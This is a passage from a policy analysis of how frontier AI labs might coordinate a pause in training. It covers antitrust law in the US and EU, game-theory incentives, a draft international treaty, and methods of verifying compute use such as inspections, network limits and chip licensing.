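A more serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry leader shapes the rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process too expensive for generic drugmakers. It argues that mandatory testing and a government power to block releases would restrict open models.

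This argument has some merit. A company with thousands of staff can absorb the cost of audits more easily than a small one, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot withdraw them after a failed test. But the parts of Amodei's plan that would slow training should affect the leading companies first, since they reach new capability thresholds before anyone else. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei opposes using federal law to shield companies from liability, too. A company seeking protection would normally want both the ceiling and the shield.

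Anthropic's lobbying has been less consistent than the essay. In October a draft bill it was promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part about whether federal rules should override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok has another reason to doubt the capture theory, according to UA.News. He says companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public.

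Some critics think Amodei's plan is much too weak. Representative Greg Casar replied that the country "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban needs no end condition, but officials would still have to decide which training runs were likely to break it.

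### Trump, Congress and China

President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". On 26 September, Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

Three days later he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei sees this as support for steps like embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An outside auditor might one day check whether companies have paused training, but the signatories did not agree to a pause.

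Congress may become more receptive. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders have backed calls for an AI bill. Trump could still veto a bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

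Amodei shares part of Trump's concern about China and wants any slowdown to preserve the US lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports for this, such as restricting sales of advanced chips to China and improving protection against model theft. thezvi thinks the US lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes.

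Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and preserve American dominance. Its hostility is unsurprising, because Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips. The restrictions might make China more willing to negotiate if Amodei offered to relax them in return for a verified pause, but he has not done so.

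After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange was due by November. On 30 November Amodei welcomed the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation. Either government could use the channel to warn the other about a runaway system, and perhaps to ask it to stop training one, but the government that received the request could refuse.

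## Getting several developers to stop at the same time

A developer asked to stop training will want to know whether its rivals are stopping too. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a safety test at one company, the others stop work too. Felstead considers this the most developed proposal for a pause.

### From a failed test to a restart

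Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises the scheme in five steps:

1. Frontier models undergo tests for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure. They too stop developing and deploying similar models and publish no related research.
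4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

A rival could argue that its half-trained model is not "similar" to the one that failed, and nobody could test that claim without training the model further. A FLOP threshold would be cruder but would leave less to argue about.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who can call the pause and what obliges the other developers to join it.

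| Version | Who can call the pause | Why rivals would stop | US antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, for itself only | Public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A developer whose model fails, by notifying the others | A contract among the developers | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Each developer's own contract with the auditor | Real, but easier to defend |
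| Legal requirement | Whoever the law names | The law | None |

In a pausing agreement, a third party runs the tests, but a developer that fails has to report the failure itself and has a reason to delay. A shared auditor removes that problem by telling all the developers directly. However, if the auditor wrongly reported a failure, the whole group would stop. If four developers each left 100,000 accelerators idle for six weeks at $2 an hour per accelerator, they would lose about $800 million between them. An auditor with a borderline result would come under heavy pressure to call it a pass, so the contracts should probably provide for a quick second test.

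Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but saw several practical and legal obstacles, above all the risk of breaking antitrust law. Their versions that use an auditor or a legal requirement partly address the antitrust problem.

Developers could also time their tests strategically. A company that has just finished a training run loses little from a pause, so it could submit its model for testing when a failure would most hurt a rival in the middle of a run. Testing on fixed dates, or each time training has used a set amount of compute, would make this harder.

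### Seven days' notice and a run with ten days left

Developers are rarely at the same point in their runs, so a stop on the same date affects them differently. Suppose a run needs *r* more days, the notice period is *L* days, and extra chips can speed up the run by a factor *s*. During the notice period the developer can do *s* × *L* days' worth of training at the old speed, so it finishes before the stop if

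r ≤ s × L

With 10 days of training left, seven days' notice and a speed-up of 1.5, the developer can do 10.5 days' worth of training before the deadline, so it finishes its model about eight hours early. A rival that starts with 70 days left and has the same notice and speed-up will enter the pause with only a checkpoint and 59.5 days' worth of training left.

The notice period would have to be shorter than *r*/*s*, or 6.7 days, to stop the first run before it finishes. A requester usually won't know *r* or *s*. Adding 50% more chips normally speeds up training by less than 50%, because the chips spend more time exchanging data. But a developer in a hurry could cut the run short and accept a slightly weaker model.

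A requester can still estimate how many runs would finish before the pause starts. If runs last 90 days and the announcement comes at a random point in each, the share that finish is *s* × *L* ÷ 90, where *s* is the speed-up and *L* is the days of notice. With a speed-up of 1.5, seven days' notice lets about 12% of runs finish. A developer would need roughly 31 days' notice to cancel all its upcoming Google reservations without charge, but that would let 52% of runs finish and defeat much of the pause's purpose. It makes more sense to give a few hours' notice, enough to save a checkpoint, and settle separately who pays for the bookings.

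### Cut-offs by date, by compute and by run

Instead of a stop date, the requester could set a limit on the compute used so far, or let developers finish the runs they have already started. Suppose the same two developers are each doing a 90-day run on 100,000 accelerators, which together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The leader is on day 80 and its rival is on day 20.

| Cut-off | Leader, with 10 days left | Rival, with 70 days left | Main way around it |
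|---|---|---|---|
| A date seven days away | Finishes if it can speed up by half | Stops with about 60 days left | Speeding up or shortening the run |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Stops at once | Trains for nine more days | Splitting the run or leaving out some stages |
| Current runs may finish | Finishes in 10 days | Finishes in 70 days | Starting extra runs before the deadline |

A date is the easiest cut-off to check, because the verifier only has to establish whether a cluster is training on a certain day. But it also gives developers a reason to train as fast as they can before that day. A compute limit doesn't, because adding chips only makes a developer reach the limit sooner. However, the verifier needs reliable records from the start of the run to enforce a compute limit, and developers must agree on whether later stages such as RL training count towards the total.

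Permission to finish current runs would be the easiest to negotiate, because no developer would lose a partly trained model or pay for chips left idle mid-run. But it would take ten weeks for all training to stop, and developers would have a strong reason to start new runs before the deadline and call them current. To prevent this, the agreement could let developers finish only runs that were listed, with their planned FLOP, before pause negotiations began. The notices that developers send the European Commission about planned training compute could supply part of such a list.

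For a requester worried about the next generation of models, letting developers finish their current runs is a poor choice, since the run closest to completion may produce the most dangerous model. Setting a stop date with very short notice is better, especially if developers also agree not to use or release any model they complete during the notice period. That agreement would remove most of the reward for rushing to finish.

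### Stopping late and restarting late

If one developer stops *d* days after everyone else and they all restart together, it gains *d* days of training on its rivals. With 100,000 accelerators, three extra days come to 7.2 million accelerator-hours.

A developer gains much more if the delay lets it finish a run, which happens when *r* ≤ *s* × (*L* + *d*). For example, a developer with 10 days of training left, seven days' notice and no extra chips can finish by stopping three days late, and then has the finished model for the rest of a six-week pause. A verifier with limited time should therefore check the runs closest to completion first.

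Restarts may be even more uneven. A developer that owns its chips can resume on the day the pause ends, but one whose reservation expired during the pause has to find new capacity, which may take weeks. If the owner stopped three days late and the renter restarts 14 days after the owner, the owner has gained 17 days of training, even though both nominally observed the same pause. A company that expects to be the renter has a good reason not to join.

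The developers could agree that nobody restarts until everyone has chips, but the slowest company could then delay the others. A less strict rule would limit early restarters to part of their former computing power until the rest have restarted. If the owner ran at half speed during the renter's 14-day wait, the renter would fall seven days behind instead of 14. Any such rule would require developers to give notice of restarts much more promptly than OpenAI did in October.

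### When each developer would stop

A developer's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In the table below, higher numbers are better for the developer, and its rival faces the same choices and payoffs. The value *t* is what the developer gets from continuing while its rival stops.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 3 | 0 |
| Developer continues | *t* | 1 |

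If *t* is 2, each developer prefers to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the main obstacle to stopping together is a lack of trust. If *t* is 4, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by stopping together.

Even in the easier game, a developer needs fairly high trust in its rival. If the rival stops with probability *p* and *t* is 2, stopping is worth 3*p* on average and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the developer should stop only if *p* is above one half. If it has three rivals, and the pause fails when any one of them continues, it needs to be about 79% confident that each will stop, assuming they decide independently.

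People close to the industry disagree about whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that US companies feel locked in one with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees, because he thinks the situation has become so dangerous that continuing is irrational for anyone, and that each company that stops makes it easier for the next. On his view, the payoffs in the table for continuing have fallen below those for stopping, so a developer should stop even if its rival doesn't. thezvi did not fully agree with Irving but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

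The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lend some support to Irving's view, since neither company is known to have waited for a rival to promise to stop too. But the companies stopped only some of their work, mostly for a few weeks, and a full standstill would cost far more.

The value of *t* also changes during a run. A developer with 10 days left has a lot to gain by continuing, while one that released a new model last week has much less. A requester that can choose when to ask should therefore look for a time when several developers are between runs.

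### Anthropic's pledge and its lead

Developers used to make promises that did not depend on what their rivals did. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling whenever it could no longer keep up with its own safety procedures. In an August 2026 letter reproduced by thezvi, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this pledge and similar 2025 pledges by Meta and OpenAI, and called on all three to honour them.

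By then Anthropic had already changed its policy. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported. The change makes sense for a company that believes a less careful rival would take its place. But if every developer adopted it, only the leader could be obliged to pause, and only until its lead was no longer significant. A company that is three months ahead and regards two months as a significant lead would stop for a month at most, and no company would stop if the leaders were level.

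According to Felstead, the Anthropic Institute added a more promising condition in June, writing that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. If Anthropic means this, it is playing the assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to make this offer, because it would lose nothing by making it and might persuade rivals to stop.

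A rival that wanted to accept the offer also wouldn't know what terms it was agreeing to. The institute wants several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. But it does not name those developers or specify those terms.

### Commitments that wait for others

A conditional commitment could solve part of this problem. Each developer signs a promise to stop that takes effect only when enough others have signed. A developer that signs early risks almost nothing, because it keeps training until then.

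Suppose there are five frontier developers and the commitment requires all five to sign. If the promises are binding, each signatory compares a world in which everyone stops with one in which everyone continues. Those outcomes have payoffs of 3 and 1 in the table, so signing is worthwhile even if *t* is 4. But any of the five can block the pause or demand concessions for its signature.

If the pause takes effect once four of the five companies sign, no single company can veto it, but each is tempted to be the one that stays out. Once four have signed, the fifth can join them and get 3, or keep training and get *t*. In a prisoner's dilemma, *t* is greater than 3, so it stays out. The other four may foresee this and hesitate, particularly if the likely holdout is close behind them. A compromise would require signatures from named leaders and let the pause lapse if an outsider came within a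 set distance of the frontier.

Conditions protect a developer from stopping alone, but they do not stop it from cheating after the pause begins. Preventing that requires a penalty, which could be a deposit that each company loses if the verifier catches it training. With *t* at 4, a deposit worth slightly more than 1 on the table's scale would make cheating unattractive if detection were certain. If the verifier caught only half the violations, the deposit would have to be worth more than 2. Better verification therefore reduces the deposit that companies need to put down.

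A workable commitment would also need a deadline for signatures, a start date, and a test for when training can resume. The developers' lawyers would probably want the commitment to take effect only after competition authorities have cleared it.

### What US antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are normally in this group, and a joint promise to stop developing new products looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

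Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

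Some lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. He thinks they are protected by the ancillary-restraints doctrine, which permits a restriction that companies reasonably need for a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have made their legal position harder to defend by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols and treated any delay as a side effect. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

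The arrangement that sounds lawful doesn't guarantee that developers will stop at the same time. Felstead points out that commitments, notices, verification and penalties make a pause work, but would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim the companies reached an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The subscribers argue that slower progress reduces the value of what they pay for. They accept that a company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And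 SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

Praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially since the essay said training could continue. The subscribers may also struggle to prove harm. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims against Google because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers might likewise have to show which better models they would have had. A real standstill would make their case easier to prove, because there would be a signed agreement and a list of interrupted runs.

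Competition officials have so far offered to meet with developers but have given them little protection from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and invited developers to bring him their concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he alluded to a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. That statement is less reassuring for a company that wants to agree with rivals on a date to stop training than for one that wants to warn them about a dangerous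 flaw.

The companies disagree about what they need. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

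Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One objected to weighing safety against lost competition, arguing that agencies lack both the mandate and the expertise to do it. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

Competitors also lack general guidance on collaboration, because the Biden administration withdrew the 2000 guidelines without replacing them. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) calls the withdrawal a harmful mistake. The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security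 risks.

### Does an auditor or a government request help?

An independent auditor helps somewhat. Felstead thinks the developers have a reasonable argument for the rule of reason if the auditor applies objective tests and has no discretion. But one company's failed test still reduces another company's output, even if the two have never signed anything together.

A recent ruling on hotel prices suggests that separate contracts may not protect developers from antitrust claims. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room rates through shared software. The Legal 500 reports that the court gave weight to the hotels' alleged knowledge that their competitors were also supplying private data. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025. Neither case concerned safety, but a plaintiff could compare an AI auditor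 to the software company. The auditor would be safer if it told rivals only that they must stop and kept each company's test results, training plans and release dates confidential.

A government order solves the antitrust problem almost completely, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. A government request protects them much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by government employees would not have given oil companies immunity for a price-fixing scheme. If officials ask each developer separately and each decides for itself, there may be no agreement to challenge. The risk returns if a developer replies that it will stop only if its rivals do, as a developer in an assurance game would want to.

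Developers have two options between a request and an order. They could describe a planned standstill to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. The letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, though according to Mondaq such guidance may persuade a court. Hammond prefers a government-approved voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take under the agreement. He would have an industry group fund outside evaluations and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays. This looks like the best existing route for a conditional commitment, because the defence also applies to private lawsuits. But the administration must be willing, and Ferguson's comments suggest that at least part of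 it isn't.

### Competition law in the EU

An American exemption would not protect developers from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit production or technical development. A joint pause on training closely fits that description.

Clubic recalls that the European Commission fined several carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on reducing emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. The case shows that an agreement about the pace of technical improvement can break the law even if it doesn't involve prices. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the carmakers were withholding cleaner technology, whereas AI developers would be delaying technology they considered dangerous.

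Under Article 101, companies can try to justify any agreement, which the American *per se* rule does not allow. They must show that the agreement brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no more restrictions than necessary and leaves some competition in place. A short pause with a defined purpose and an outside verifier would have a better chance than an open-ended one. Hua and Belfield's *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines 14 forms of cooperation between AI developers and suggests ways to reduce the conflicts with EU law. Regulators may still be hard to persuade. Perlman's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (2026) reports that the EU's top antitrust enforcer argued in September 2026 that competition reduces the risks of AI.

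As in the US, the ban would not apply to a pause if a law left developers no choice, but encouragement from officials would not exempt them. If the Commission asked several developers to stop training and they agreed among themselves how to do it, they would still have to justify that agreement under Article 101.

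## A draft treaty to halt training and the means of checking it

A treaty could oblige many countries to order a halt to training at the same time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with current methods.

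The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. That might take decades, far longer than any of the 2026 pauses. The paper acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign. The draft is still useful for planning a shorter pause, because a verifier would face many of the same problems even if the pause lasted six weeks.

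### The limits on training

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission beforehand, and smaller runs need none. Further training of models that existed before the agreement must stay below 10²³ FLOP. Nobody can take back open models that people have already downloaded, but governments could still prevent large improvements to them.

These limits are low; the ban would begin at a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities than their training compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limits low to leave a margin in case training methods improve.

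Before a run that needs permission, the developer would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The Coalition Technical Body, the agency in charge of daily operations, could ask for checkpoints during the run. If it found worrying abilities or behaviour, it could pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe.

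This would explicitly give an outside party the power to stop a run midway, which neither SB 1047 nor the EU AI Act clearly does. But it would mostly apply to runs that are tiny by frontier standards, since larger ones would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

### Which chips, and by when

A limit on training is hard to enforce if the chips can't be located. The draft therefore covers every cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have to find these clusters, register them and bring them into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move into bigger facilities and their owners would use them remotely.

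The timetable starts with the largest clusters. The middle column shows how quickly each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips do low-precision arithmetic at half their rated speed.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under three hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
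| 16 | Two years | Year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, registration comes at about the time the cluster could complete a banned run. A cluster of 100,000 chips could complete several on the first day, but it would be very hard to hide. Scher and colleagues also want governments to start tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips, train inspectors and prepare sites before the agreement takes effect.

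The timetable's two-year deadline conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate every covered cluster, however small. A cluster of 50 chips could complete a banned run in about eight months, well before the two-year deadline.

The paper also outlines a political path to the agreement, which starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then adds advance notice of large training runs and trials of verification. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps, but the two governments have announced nothing close to the later ones.

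### Runs under way and chips that nobody can check

The draft has no separate rule for a run already in progress when the agreement takes effect. Since the ban covers any run that exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, a frontier run already past that point would have to stop at once. If a country discovered such a run later, it would have to report and halt it, and the run could resume only with the technical body's approval.

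A run at an earlier stage is harder to classify. Its developer might claim the full 10²⁴ FLOP allowed for a new model. The technical body might count the half-trained model as an existing one, which would leave only 10²³ FLOP. The difference would be a few hours of training on a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

The draft does not specify what happens to the checkpoint of a halted run. It mentions compensation for owners who hand over their chips, but not for developers who have rented chips and can no longer use them as planned.

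Under the draft treaty, if the technical body decides that it cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved checks must continually confirm that they stay off. An operator that wants to keep its chips running therefore has a strong reason to make them easy to check. The rule could also shut down a lot of ordinary business in the first months, because many methods for checking running chips are not ready.

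### Chips that are off and chips that are busy

Checking that chips are off is comparatively easy. An inspector can count the machines, seal their power connections and leave a camera behind. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so restarting 10,000 of them at full power would add at least seven megawatts to the site's consumption. A meter like those that confirm power cuts in Texas would show the increase. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats a complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when other checks leave doubt, because the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

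A pause that allows inference is much harder to verify, because chips keep running to answer customers' questions and the verifier has to show that none of them is training a model. Developers earn more during such a pause, but they also have to reveal more about what their chips are doing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) survey the available methods. The table is based mainly on their assessments.

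| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips that are missing, moved or switched on | What running chips compute | Usable at once, given access |
| Power sensors | How hard a cluster is working | Training that resembles permitted work | Meters exist, but the analysis is unreliable against a determined state |
| Network speed limits | They block large runs spread over many groups of chips | Training within one group | Probably feasible with small changes to existing equipment |
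| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Activity on chips without a tap | Devices and analysis still need development |
| Rerunning declared work | False entries in the records | Work that nobody declared | Needs a cluster that both sides trust |
| Records of all compute use | Unexplained chip time | Undeclared chips and convincing false entries | Providers keep basic records; confidential checks need development |
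| Controls on the chip | Unapproved software or a changed location | Chips whose owner has defeated the controls | Basic features exist; strong versions were years away |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | A small, loyal team | Usable at once |

### Inspectors, sensors and network limits

Nuclear inspections offer precedents for checking a halt in training. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Inspectors could use the same methods from the first day of a standstill that required chips to sit idle, if developers let them in.

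Power sensors help less once the chips are running. Scher and Thiergart think a verifier would struggle to identify a job from its power use if a state were trying to hide training. Temporary access to the code would help, because the verifier could measure the power use of known jobs and then compare other jobs with them.

A more promising method relies on chips exchanging far more data when they train a model together than when they answer questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow connections between groups. The slow connections would be fast enough to carry text in and out, but too slow for the updates that chips must share in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing anyone's code.

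How well slow connections work depends on the training limit. At the speed in the draft's timetable, a single group of 128 H100s on its own would take about 91 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 25 years to reach 10²⁶. Slow connections would therefore protect a pause on frontier pretraining much better than they would protect the draft's lower limit. They would also be less useful against RL training, because some groups could generate and score answers for later use while looking like ordinary inference.

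Network taps go further by intercepting the data that chips exchange and checking whether it is consistent with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think developers could fit some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a related device, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

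### Rerunning work and accounting for every hour

A verifier can also check the operator's own account of what its chips did. The operator records the code, data and results of each piece of work. The verifier picks some entries at random, repeats them on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and compares the results. If a share *f* of the entries is false and the verifier reruns *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one false entry is

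1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of entries are false, 300 reruns give a 95% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false entry, which is not yet true. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun as an open problem. The same model can also give slightly different outputs each time it runs, and the verifier has to tell this variation from deception. Setting up a trusted cluster is another obstacle, because the United States and China would each have to believe that it leaked nothing to the other.

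Checking individual entries is not enough if the operator has left some work out. With compute accounting, the verifier adds up all the verified work and asks whether enough time remains for a forbidden run:

unexplained accelerator-hours = number of accelerators × hours − accelerator-hours of verified work

Over a six-week pause, 100,000 accelerators could run for a combined 100.8 million hours. At the speed used earlier for SB 1047, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit, takes about 694,000 of those hours, or 0.7%. The operator would have to account for more than 99.3% of the hours to rule out a breach, compared with about 31% to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

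Even an honest operator would find it hard to reach 99.3% accuracy, because machines fail and sit idle. On the Solar Open cluster, about 3.4% of the time fell outside the main training sessions. The verifier would also need power readings to confirm that chips recorded as idle were idle. A requester can make verification much easier by choosing a high FLOP limit, but runs below the limit could then continue.

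### Controls on the chip

Many AI chips already have security features that can confirm which software they are running or protect data from the machine's operator. With stronger versions, a verifier could get a trustworthy log of each chip's work. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. But a state might not trust a chip made in a rival country, and owners might have to replace chips with weak security.

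A chip could also help prove its location by responding to signals from servers around the world. The time each response took would limit how far the chip could be from that server. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that strong controls would take two to five years to develop, with weaker ones possible in months. In late 2025 they saw no significant progress since that estimate and thought strong controls were still two to five years away. Retrofitting existing chips might take another year or two if governments already knew where the chips were.

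In the meantime, people may be a better source of information. A large training run involves many engineers, and a protected whistleblower could reveal that it had restarted. The draft would void non-disclosure agreements that prevent such reports and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes simple enough to use early, though their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

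### Licences that expire

After finding a violation, a verifier still has to get somebody to stop it. With an expiring licence, the chip stops by itself unless an authority renews its permission to run. The authority issues a digitally signed code that is valid for a fixed time or amount of computing, and the chip checks the signature. Researchers call this offline licensing because the operator can enter a new code without connecting the chip to the internet. An expired licence would also defeat automatic restarts, as lapsed GPU licences did by accident on the Solar Open cluster.

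*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" made up of 11 mechanisms, including offline licensing. The plan is meant to prevent training above a compute threshold, which Koopmanschap and Barten give as 10²⁵ FLOP. It also includes compute caps built into the hardware, a global chip register, identity checks on customers, and controls on exports and production. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare a chip that blocks a forbidden run to an employer that withholds tax from wages, because both act before anyone has to chase a violation.

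Despite its name, the plan has no single button, and Scher and colleagues accept that some mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that need hardware changes. A firmware update (to the software built into a device) could add some controls to existing chips, but owners could decline to install it. The researchers suggest bundling such updates with security fixes, though they doubt that current chips could resist tampering by a state.

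The length of the licence also determines how long training can continue after a pause is called. If an authority renews a 30-day licence the day before a pause, the developer can train for another 29 days, long enough for many runs to finish. A one-day licence would avoid this, but a missed renewal could shut down a data centre by accident. Unless the licence distinguishes training from inference, its expiry also stops inference for customers.

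It is also unclear who should control renewal. Scher and colleagues mention an optional arrangement in which several countries must approve each renewal, so any one of them could shut down another's chips by refusing. That would discourage a country from leaving the agreement. Baker and colleagues, worried about abuse, suggest instead requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would prevent one government from cutting off a rival's hospitals and banks in an unrelated dispute, but would also let a violator's ally block a shutdown.

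### Hidden capacity

All these checks work only on chips the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in a July 2026 paper that finding hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the computing power needed for dangerous training falls.

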